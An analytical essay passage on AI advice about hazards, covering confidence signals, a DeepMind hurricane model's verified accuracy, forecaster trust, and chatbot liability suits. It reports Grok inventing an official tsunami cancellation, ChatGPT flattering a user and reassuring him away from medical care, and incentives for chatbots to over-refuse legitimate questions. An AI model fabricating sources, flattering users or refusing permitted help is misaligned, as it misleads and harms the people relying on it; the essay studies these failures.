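A company could add "this may be wrong" to every answer, but this true warning wouldn't help users tell which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that a model that hedges uniformly "provides no signal." This is so even for a perfectly calibrated model, such as one that is right 60% of the time and gives its confidence as 60% on every answer. Similarly, an earthquake forecaster who quotes the long-term average every week doesn't tell the public when the risk is higher.

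Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers about voting and 14 are wrong. If all 100 carry a warning, a voter with time to check 35 has to choose them at random and will find about five of the errors. If the chatbot instead puts a warning on only 35 answers, and these include ten of the errors, the voter can check those 35 and find all ten. The other four errors are among the 65 answers without a warning, where the voter is now less likely to look for them. The warnings in this example separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as current confidence signals do in the studies that Yona and colleagues review.

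Refusing to answer when in doubt also has a drawback, because it withholds correct answers along with wrong ones. In a simulation with a typical confidence signal, Yona and colleagues found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Users can be left without an answer, as in Gardner's test, where 32% of the responses to voting questions in Spanish were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

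Yona and colleagues propose that a chatbot should sound confident only when it would probably give the same answer if asked again. Grok would have failed this test in July 2025, because it gave opposite answers within minutes. But the test would not catch a model that reads the same outdated page every time and repeats the same wrong date. Yona and colleagues accept that such confident mistakes would remain and that only better knowledge can fix them.

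This is also why calibration alone isn't enough. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that calibration should become a primary target for evaluating and improving models. Yona and colleagues would give priority to measuring whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure is more useful to someone asking one question about a tsunami, because confidence that is accurate on average over thousands of answers doesn't show whether to believe a particular one.

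Every chatbot answer about immediate danger should link to the official warning, however confident the model is. Suppose that looking up the warning costs 50 cents of someone's time, and that a person who wrongly stays on the shore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. With a life valued at $1 million, as before, the expected loss from wrongly staying is $1,000, so checking is worthwhile if the chance that the chatbot is wrong exceeds 1 in 2,000. No test described here suggests that chatbots are nearly that reliable. Unlike a general disclaimer, a link gives people a quick way to check the answer.

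### Is it safe to sleep at home tonight?

Someone in the invented town, where small tremors have continued for days, asks a chatbot this question. A typical cautious answer might be: "Small tremors are common and usually don't lead to a larger earthquake, so you should be fine at home. If you're worried, follow the advice of your local authorities." Every statement is defensible, but the chatbot could have given the same answer on any night of the year, and the answer leaves out that the tremors have raised the danger.

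A better answer, using the town's figures and an imaginary national forecast, would be:

> Nobody can rule out a destructive earthquake tonight, but one is very unlikely. The national earthquake institute puts the chance of one in your town over the next seven days, including tonight, at about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly a hundred times the chance in an ordinary week, which is about 1 in 100,000. It's safer to sleep in a room with no heavy furniture that could fall on you. If your home is an old masonry building or has new cracks, you are in more danger than most people in town, and it may be worth spending the night somewhere safer. If you normally go outside after a strong shock, these figures are no reason to stop. The institute issued this forecast at 6 p.m. today, and it was still current at 9:40 p.m. A stronger shock would change it, so it's worth checking the institute's page before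 you go to bed. If the page differs from this answer, the page is the better guide.

The first paragraph gives both the probability and the base rate, because either one alone could mislead. It includes the words "including tonight" because experiments have found that people tend to place the danger toward the end of a forecast period. Spread evenly over the week, the chance for one night is about 1 in 7,000. The answer uses the weekly figure instead, so that readers can find the same number on the institute's page. It gives no percentage for the chatbot's confidence, since some readers would take "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance of a safe night.

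The advice follows from the cost-loss rule, under which changing rooms was already worthwhile in this town. A $20 night in the car is worthwhile only for people in the weakest buildings, where the chance for one night just exceeds the 1 in 10,000 threshold. The advice mentions going outside because some victims at L'Aquila, according to their relatives, gave up the habit of doing so after an official reassured them.

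The times matter as much as the probabilities, and official tsunami messages already include them. On the evening of the Kamchatka earthquake, the National Weather Service numbered its messages, gave the time each was issued, listed the coasts still under warning and promised an update within 60 minutes. Someone in Hawaii who saw the number and time of the latest official message beside Grok's claim could have checked the claim in seconds.

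The better answer would also make an invented forecast or time of issue more convincing. It is several times as long as the vague one, and Steyvers and colleagues found that length raises trust even when it adds no accuracy. Grok had named an official source and an exact time for a cancellation that never happened. Software should therefore copy the figures and times from the institute's data rather than let the model write them from memory. If the software cannot reach the data, the chatbot should tell the user and give no number.

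Many places have no published probability for a chatbot to quote. Italy's official forecasts were still not public in 2024, so a chatbot answering a resident of L'Aquila could have said only that no public forecast was available, that tremors make a destructive earthquake more likely than usual, and that one remained unlikely. It could still have recommended sleeping in the safer room and given the phone number of the civil protection office. Nobody has tested either version of the answer on people during a swarm, so it is unclear how many would move their beds.

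## An AI hurricane model advising official forecasters

In June 2025, Google DeepMind opened Weather Lab, a website with experimental hurricane forecasts from an AI model, and announced that the model would support the US National Hurricane Center that season (Google DeepMind, 2025). The center, part of the National Weather Service, writes the official forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Its forecasters compare the AI model's output with that of other models and then decide what to tell the public, whereas a chatbot answers residents directly.

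### What the model produces

The model, WeatherNext Cyclones, produces an ensemble, a set of possible futures for the same storm. Each one gives the storm's position, maximum wind speed and size every six hours for up to 15 days. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works. It starts from two snapshots of the global atmosphere taken six hours apart and predicts the next one. It then uses that prediction as the latest snapshot and repeats the step. Small random changes to the neural network at each step make the runs diverge, much as real weather could from the same start. The developers trained the model on decades of global weather data and on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones.

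If 40 of 50 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the model's probability for that town is 80%. When the runs stay close together, forecasters have reason to be more confident. Alet and colleagues found that the spread of predicted tracks matched the actual errors well, but the spread of predicted wind speeds was slightly too narrow.

The ensemble grew from 50 runs in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The larger number matters most for unlikely outcomes. Suppose a storm has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting a certain city. An ensemble of 50 will have no run that hits the city 78% of the time, and if one run does, the forecast probability will be 2%, four times too high. An ensemble of 1,000 will have about five. The larger ensemble helps people whose precautions cost little compared with the loss they could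 prevent, who should act at low probabilities under the cost-loss rule. For precautions worth taking at a 1 in 1,000 chance, Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 runs made seven days ahead were more valuable than 50 runs made five days ahead.

### From the model to the public forecast

During a storm, the center issues a forecast every six hours. Forecasters start the noon forecast at noon Universal Time and issue it at 3 p.m. The model's noon run isn't ready until about 6:30 p.m., so they use the 6 a.m. run and shift it to match the storm's actual position and strength at noon. They do the same with the large physics-based models, which are also too slow.

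Physics-based models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while the AI model applies patterns from past weather. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the two kinds of model make different types of errors, which makes them more useful together. Forecasters have long relied on a consensus, an average of several models, for this reason. If two unbiased models have equally large errors with a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

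√((1 + r) / 2)

With a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces the error by only 5%. With a correlation of 0.4, it reduces it by 16%.

The AI model's errors were about as closely correlated with those of physics-based models as those models' errors were with one another, and often less so. Alet and colleagues calculated that adding the model to the center's consensus in past seasons, with a weight chosen from 2022 storms, would have cut track errors by 28% on average and wind-speed errors by 6%. The existing consensus predicted wind speed several days ahead better than the AI model alone did, so the physics-based models were still useful.

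A specialist at the center chooses the final forecast of a storm's track and strength, and the public advisory ends with that forecaster's name. On its page, Google DeepMind refers readers to their national weather service for official forecasts and warnings. The center issues the hurricane warnings, but state and local officials order evacuations. This division of roles is close to the separation of advisers from decision-makers that the international commission recommended to Italy after L'Aquila.

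The separation is incomplete, because anyone can look up the model's latest tracks on Weather Lab without the forecaster's judgment about whether to believe them.

### How accurate it was

After each season the center reconstructs where every storm went and how strong it was, then measures the errors. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compare the 2025 forecasts on identical sets of cases. The model's entry is the average of its ensemble, in the version that forecasters could use before their deadline. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometers each):

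| Average track error, 2025 | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 81.4 | 168.5 | 52.6 | 111.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 66.5 | 173.1 | 45.3 | 87.3 |
| Corrected consensus | 87.4 | 162.4 | 57.3 | 121.3 |
| European physics-based model | 102.7 | 174.5 | 71.0 | 136.1 |
| US global physics-based model | 128.6 | 362.3 | 78.2 | 159.1 |

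The corrected consensus is an average that gives more weight to models with better records and adjusts for their usual biases. For intensity, the table includes a high-resolution US model built for hurricanes. Errors are in knots (1.15 miles per hour each):

| Average wind-speed error, 2025 | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
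|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 14.6 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 14.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| Corrected consensus | 17.7 | 21.3 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| US hurricane model | 16.2 | 21.8 | 13.8 | 12.0 |

At three days, the model's Atlantic track error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage there slight. That advantage was gone by five days, but in the eastern Pacific the model's error was still 22% smaller at that lead time. Hogsett says in the Q&A that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. That was true of tracks in earlier years, but the center's figures for 2025 contradict it at most lead times.

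The five-day averages come from only 59 Atlantic and 49 Pacific forecasts, many for the same few storms, so one unusual hurricane could change the ranking. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific storms because the model was not yet available.

The center has not yet published its official figures for 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives preliminary figures for storms up to 6 September, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. The model's five-day track error was up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two predicted wind speed about equally well, and the corrected consensus predicted it best.

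The people scoring the forecasts are not fully independent of the model, because Cangialosi, Martinez, Franklin and Hogsett are coauthors of the paper by Alet and colleagues. However, the forecasts and the reconstructed tracks are in public files, so outsiders can recalculate the result.

A good record for one AI model doesn't carry over to another. The European weather center's AI model predicted tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but showed "basically" no skill on intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues acknowledge in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (2026) that AI weather models persistently underestimate storm intensity. Because track and intensity errors are published separately, a forecaster can use such a model for track and ignore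 its intensity forecasts.

### Melissa and Lowell

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. Four days earlier, when Melissa was still a tropical storm, the center forecast that a major hurricane would cross the west of the island, and the predicted track was off by only 11 nautical miles. Slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, rank Google DeepMind's model first for Melissa's track, with accuracy about equal to or slightly better than that of the official forecast. Hogsett recalls that the AI models settled very early on the likely track and strength.

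Google DeepMind credits its model with helping the center make a "historic forecast" that gave people time to prepare. That is plausible, but nobody can know what the center would have forecast without it. Hogsett warns against judging a tool by one storm and says traditional models did better in other cases, which he doesn't name.

The model did less well with Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in early September 2026. In the three days before its closest approach, Lowell's track shifted well to the east, which put Kauai and Niihau at risk of a direct hit. According to Local 10, the model's successive forecasts jumped around before settling on the eastward shift, while the official forecast moved east in small steps. Anyone who acted on each new run could have prepared, stood down and prepared again. Franklin thought the official forecast had the right track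 sooner.

Yet the model had the smallest average track error for Lowell. If one forecast is too far west and the next is too far east, the average includes two moderate errors but doesn't reflect the change of direction between them. That change is a problem for people deciding whether to evacuate. The center therefore measures consistency as well as accuracy, and accepts slightly larger errors to keep the forecast steadier.

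### Why forecasters can use this advice

Hurricane forecasts can be checked within days. In 2025, the center issued 240 Atlantic and 298 eastern Pacific forecasts, each giving a storm's position at up to eight future times. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports 30 named storms in the two basins in 2026, even though the Atlantic was quiet. These forecasts are far from independent, but they let the center learn within a season or two how much weight to give a new model.

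Even some dangerous exceptions happen often enough to test forecasts of them. Rapid intensification, a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, occurred 23 times in the Atlantic in 2025. Forecasters score predictions of it by dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. Alet and colleagues report that their model raised this score from just under 0.3 for earlier models to 0.5, which still means one miss or false alarm for every hit. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three AI models on 178 cyclones. It found that the two already in operational use improved on the European physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is evidence against the common worry that machine learning works only for ordinary weather.

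The record of past errors also determines the uncertainty shown in the public forecast. The center's maps show a cone around the expected track, drawn so that two-thirds of official forecasts over the past five years would have fallen inside it. For 2026, the Atlantic cone has a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. The center can narrow its cone only after its forecasts improve, whereas a chatbot can sound equally sure whether it is right or wrong. But the cone is equally wide whether a storm is easy or hard to forecast. The AI ensemble could help show the difference, because its spread changes from storm to storm.

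Finally, the center turns the forecast into a few standard messages. It issues a watch about 48 hours before it expects tropical-storm-force winds to arrive and a warning about 36 hours before. Residents don't have to interpret 1,000 possible tracks, and local officials can decide before the season what they will do at each stage. The forecaster still decides where on the coast the warning begins and ends, and the model can help the forecaster choose better without changing what a warning means.

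### AI forecasters and one-off questions

General AI systems now give probabilities for elections, wars and company results, where few of these conditions hold. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares their forecasts with people's. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) covers questions from May to August 2026, on which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

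An official would therefore be wrong to dismiss the bots' probabilities on questions like these. But the score is a team of ten's average over many unrelated questions, so it is a poor guide to how far off one bot's answer to a new question is likely to be. A hurricane forecaster knows the model's usual error for a track three days ahead, but nobody has a comparable figure for a forecast of whether a particular ceasefire will hold, because there is only one such ceasefire.

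Skill at forecasting rare disasters is even harder to measure. As with earthquake forecasts, organizers would need many thousands of questions about such events to tell a well-calibrated bot from one that always put the danger far too low. Most tournaments favor questions whose answers are in real doubt. A tie with professionals on ordinary questions is therefore very weak evidence about the accuracy of a bot's estimate for a destructive earthquake next week.

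### Too little trust and too much

The 2025 figures allow a rough check on how well the center's forecasters used the new AI model. If they had copied its tracks three days ahead, their average error would have been 18% smaller in the Atlantic and 14% smaller in the eastern Pacific. Copying its wind speeds would not have reduced their error in the Atlantic and would have made it 23% larger in the eastern Pacific. Judged by average error alone, they trusted the model too little on tracks and were right to overrule it on eastern Pacific wind speeds.

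The forecasters had good reasons for caution on tracks. It was the model's first season, and they could not have known in August how it would rank in November. They also wanted a steady forecast. However, the model's advantage over earlier ones is about a day of lead time, and a forecaster who waits two six-hour cycles to see whether a shift is real may lose half of it.

The National Hurricane Center used advice from an AI model when forecasting Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. Physics-based models first sent the storm toward Louisiana or Mississippi, while Google DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. On the morning of 7 October, the center moved its forecast track east, but not as far east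 as the AI model's, according to *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (EconoTimes, 2026). By that night, it was giving the model and the corrected consensus greater weight. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle, two days later. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the center's director said that the forecasters had been too slow to adjust the track but had predicted the storm's strength better than the model.

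Experiments in other fields have found a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

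*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) tested the common suspicion that officials defer to machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them on 1,345 civil servants, participants were no more inclined to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary because of a recent scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud. They were also judging an imaginary case, with no storm approaching and no record of the algorithm's past success.

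Because of that record, trusting the model too much could become the bigger danger at the hurricane center. A forecaster who overrules the best model and turns out wrong will have much more to explain than one who makes the same error by following it. It is also hard to tell when to doubt the model. Lowry told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why such models get a forecast right or wrong. Physics-based models provide only a partial check, because the AI model starts from an analysis of the atmosphere that a physics-based system produces, and a fault in that analysis could cause errors in both.

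The center already has the data to watch for this. After each season, it could publish how often its official track differed from the model's by more than a fixed distance, and how often those changes brought the track closer to where the storm went. If the changes usually helped, forecasters should keep making them. If there were hardly any, the forecast issued under an official's name would essentially be the model's.

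## Legal responsibility when an AI system's advice does harm

A hurricane advisory ends with a forecaster's name, even when an AI model contributed to it, but a chatbot's answer names no one responsible, and a court cannot try a chatbot. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes a mother who blames ChatGPT for her son's death: "If ChatGPT had been a person, it would be behind bars today."

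Anyone harmed by such an answer has to hold someone else responsible, such as the company that developed the model, the organization that offered it to the public, or an official who relied on it. At L'Aquila, the appeal court cleared the scientists who advised officials and convicted the official who reassured the public. Google DeepMind's hurricane model has roughly the scientists' role, because forecasters use its predictions. A chatbot used by residents both assesses the danger and tells them about it, so its developer can't argue, as the scientists did, that talking to the public was someone else's job.

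The L'Aquila defendants also faced prison. The AI cases are nearly all civil suits for money, which claimants can win by showing that their account is more likely than not true. In an unusual step, Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. The answer linked to a page that said customers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt paid C$1,630 for two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused him the reduction.

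In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024), deciding for British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, held that the airline owed its customers a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate. On causation, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which was consistent with Moffatt's questions beforehand and persistence afterwards.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated part of the company's website as a separate legal entity. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages.

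Hedley (2024), writing on *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautions that this is a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them to the tribunal. The case differs from earthquake advice too, since the airline knew its own refund rule and nobody knows whether an earthquake will come tonight. The decision is still a sensible warning to any agency with a chatbot on its website that linking to the right page may not excuse a wrong answer from the chatbot.

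### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims of defective design and failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, whereas a strict liability claim can succeed without that proof if a defective product caused the harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the parents say that OpenAI had technology to block users seeking copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

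OpenAI answered that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

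The dispute over causation resembles the one at L'Aquila, where judges had to rule out other reasons for each victim's decision. California's civil test is easier to meet because the defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, but need not have been the only one. Adam's earlier difficulties therefore do not defeat the claim by themselves. The hundred referrals could help the defendant as evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly recommended help, or the plaintiffs as evidence that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and let the conversation continue.

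The main 2026 ruling in the case was procedural. In San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy joined the case with 11 other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI had supported this, and the Raines had opposed it. As of 1 December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

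A related federal case shows that courts may have to judge causation separately for each death, even when the deaths are connected. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after long use of ChatGPT. One suit concerns whether the chatbot contributed to her death, and the federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let the federal suit proceed separately because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve every issue in it.

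Strict liability also depends on whether a chatbot is a product. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the doctrine has traditionally covered tangible products and not services. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design, but under negligence, which doesn't require a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a US court that treated a chatbot as a product, but only for claims about its design and not about the ideas it expressed. Bad advice does harm through words, so claimants have to trace those words to a design choice, such as training a model to agree with its users.

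OpenAI has raised other defenses in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow is also contesting its free-speech defense.

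### A man told to stay in his chair

Scott Winters's suit, filed in July 2026, is much closer to L'Aquila because he says false reassurance kept him at home. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) gives his side of the case, and OpenAI has not yet publicly answered much of it.

Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, began having dizzy spells in June 2025 and described them to ChatGPT. It diagnosed a nervous system disorder and drew up a plan for recovering in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave." On 13 July, hours after it told him that tenderness in his groin was "not something dangerous," blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors concluded that the clots had developed because he had moved so little.

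Winters claims that OpenAI owed its users reasonable care in design and adequate warnings. He also argues that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. In California, breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence, and OpenAI would then have to prove that it had been careful. Winters relies on two such laws, but one, on AI systems that imply they hold a medical license, took effect in January 2026, so it can hardly have set the standard for answers ChatGPT gave the previous summer.

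He has better evidence on causation than the relatives at L'Aquila, who relied on their recollections, because his chat log recorded the advice and his own reasons at the time. But it does not show what a hospital would have found. Emergency staff examined him after he collapsed on 8 June and thought he was stable. His doctors suspected that smaller clots had caused the earlier dizziness. If so, he may have been ill before ChatGPT told him to rest, but a doctor might also have caught the illness weeks before it nearly killed him.

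In OpenAI's public defense, a spokesperson said that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). In October 2024, when Winters asked about a numb thigh, ChatGPT similarly advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say that such reminders became rarer as he used it more, and eventually disappeared. If the chat log confirms this, a general statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor will be a weak defense against months of specific instructions from it.

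### The European Union's new product rules

Directive 2024/2853 will soon make it easier for claimants in Europe to win compensation. It replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market from that date and expressly includes software and AI systems. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless its developer later modifies it substantially.

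Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, and whether it can keep learning after release. A chatbot that told residents of a town there was no danger of an earthquake would probably be defective, but one that gave them the official probability and the base rate would not be defective just because an earthquake followed.

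Because outsiders can rarely tell why an AI system gave a particular answer, the directive requires judges to presume part of the case in some situations:

| The judge presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company withholds evidence that it had to disclose |
| A defect | The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use |
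| A causal link | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They would help a family whose relative stayed indoors on a chatbot's advice, but perhaps less than it seems. Technical complexity makes it hard to prove why the model gave the answer. But whether the person would otherwise have gone outside is a question about human behavior, and a judge might decide that ordinary witnesses can answer it without a presumption.

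A bigger uncertainty is whether advice counts as part of the product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on sore skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader who followed the tip suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice, not the printed paper. The new directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

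Producing an answer is probably best seen as what a chatbot's software does, whereas a newspaper only carries what a columnist wrote. An AI company could still argue that the answer is information too. No court has decided this under the new rules, because they don't yet apply.

A company cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract, including through its terms of use. Judges consider warnings when deciding what users were entitled to expect, but according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Adding "Check with your local authorities" to a false all-clear would therefore not remove the company's liability. It might reduce the compensation, because judges can take the victim's own fault into account, as a judge in L'Aquila did when she cut one award by 30%.

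The directive covers death, injury, psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so Moffatt could not have used it. It also applies to those who make and supply products, so a civil protection office that relied on an AI system's estimate would usually fall outside it. Residents suing the office would have to prove fault under national law. The European Commission had proposed a second directive to make such fault claims easier when they involve AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

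### Why Americans can rarely sue over a forecast

People in the United States who are harmed by a bad official forecast normally cannot sue the forecaster. Federal employees are immune from personal civil claims for negligence while doing their jobs, and the government becomes the defendant instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but two exceptions cover most forecasts. One protects policy judgments, such as how to spend a limited budget. The other bars claims based on misrepresentation, which the Supreme Court has held to include careless misstatements.

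In *Brown v. United States*, the families of lobstermen who drowned in a 1980 storm off Massachusetts tested the first exception. The National Weather Service had forecast much milder weather, and the wind sensor on one of its buoys had been out of order. A trial judge awarded the families damages, but an appeals court reversed in 1986, reasoning that how an agency runs its buoy network is a policy choice that judges should not second-guess.

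The protection is weaker when officials already have the facts and don't pass them on. In 1967, in *Ingham v. Eastern Air Lines*, another appeals court held the government liable for a crash in fog at a New York airport, because controllers had not told the crew that visibility had fallen, and reporting a known measurement required no policy judgment.

Both exceptions would probably cover an agency that passes on AI advice. Choosing to use Google DeepMind's hurricane model, and deciding how much weight to give it, are the kinds of judgment that *Brown* protects. The agency would be more exposed to liability if its written rules required a forecaster to check each AI forecast and nobody did, because the first exception doesn't protect employees who break a mandatory rule. An agency's chatbot that failed to mention a tsunami warning already in force would look more like the controllers in *Ingham*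 than the forecasters in *Brown*. Even then, the government could argue that the claim was really about misrepresentation.

The act does not extend to contractors, so a company that supplied the chatbot would have to find its own defense. It might argue that it had built what the government ordered, but that argument is weaker if the government never specified how the model should answer. Victims could thus end up with a claim against the developer and none against the agency whose name was on the advice. This is roughly the reverse of the outcome at L'Aquila. (American immunity from civil suits would not have protected De Bernardinis from a criminal charge.)

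### Better answers or more disclaimers

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies more careful not to give false reassurance. Critics expect companies to protect themselves by refusing to answer or by putting warnings on every answer, which don't help users tell good answers from bad.

The critics are right that the incentive favors refusing to give advice. Suppose a chatbot answers a million people who ask whether their symptoms need urgent care. It persuades 100 who would otherwise have died to go to the hospital, and wrongly reassures ten who then die at home. If it refused all the questions, those ten would live and the 100 would die. But the company can be sued over the ten deaths, while the law rarely holds anyone liable for declining to give advice. At $1 million per death, refusing would save the company $10 million in damages and result in 90 more deaths.

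Winters's lawyers argue that a reasonable company would have built "hard stops" into conversations about medical care, which is close to asking for refusal. A hard stop could have prevented the advice about the recliner. Without an exception for emergencies, it would also prevent a chatbot from telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

Medicine offers better evidence than AI does, because doctors have faced such suits for much longer. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared American service members treated in military hospitals, who could not sue over negligent care, with their families, who could. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by cost, with no measurable harm to their health. Some of what doctors do under threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to protect the doctor more than the patient.

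*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found evidence that the threat of lawsuits can also make care safer. After five states capped malpractice damages, preventable complications in their hospitals became more common relative to states without new caps. Both results can be true, since the threat of a lawsuit may lead a hospital to order a useless scan for one patient and to take more care against infection with another. Doctors also have a professional duty to treat their patients, so they can't protect themselves by refusing to help as easily as a chatbot company can.

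The evidence from AI is thinner and also mixed. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach. The timing suggests that the suit mattered, but the plans do not show that ChatGPT's answers improved. Character.AI, another chatbot company that bereaved families had sued, stopped open-ended chats for everyone under 18 in November 2025. The change removed a danger for some teenagers but also took the chats away from those who were not in danger.

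Blanket medical warnings, however, had become rarer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) compared answers to the same medical questions from models released between 2022 and 2025. The share with a disclaimer fell from 26% to about 1%. Most of those models came out before the first suits over medical advice, when companies were under little legal pressure. The companies apparently thought users preferred answers without warnings.

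That pressure is now much greater. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim that the chatbot designed a schedule for coming off anti-seizure medicine. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October.

How companies respond will depend partly on what courts accept as a defense. If a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT is not a doctor" is enough to win, a company can add one to every answer without changing the answers. Otherwise, it has to improve the answers or stop giving them. European law will soon give disclaimers much less weight than OpenAI hopes American courts will. Researchers could therefore ask chatbots in both places the same questions about danger and compare how often they warn, refuse or give a usable answer.

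## Where the comparison between earthquakes and AI holds and where it fails

A small, changing probability is as hard to use when it comes from an AI system as when it comes from a seismologist. The practices that help people use earthquake forecasts should therefore help with AI advice too. The comparison is weaker where a practice depends on something specific to earthquakes, such as a long catalog of past events or a hazard that is unaffected by what people say about it.

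### Publishing regularly and giving the base rate

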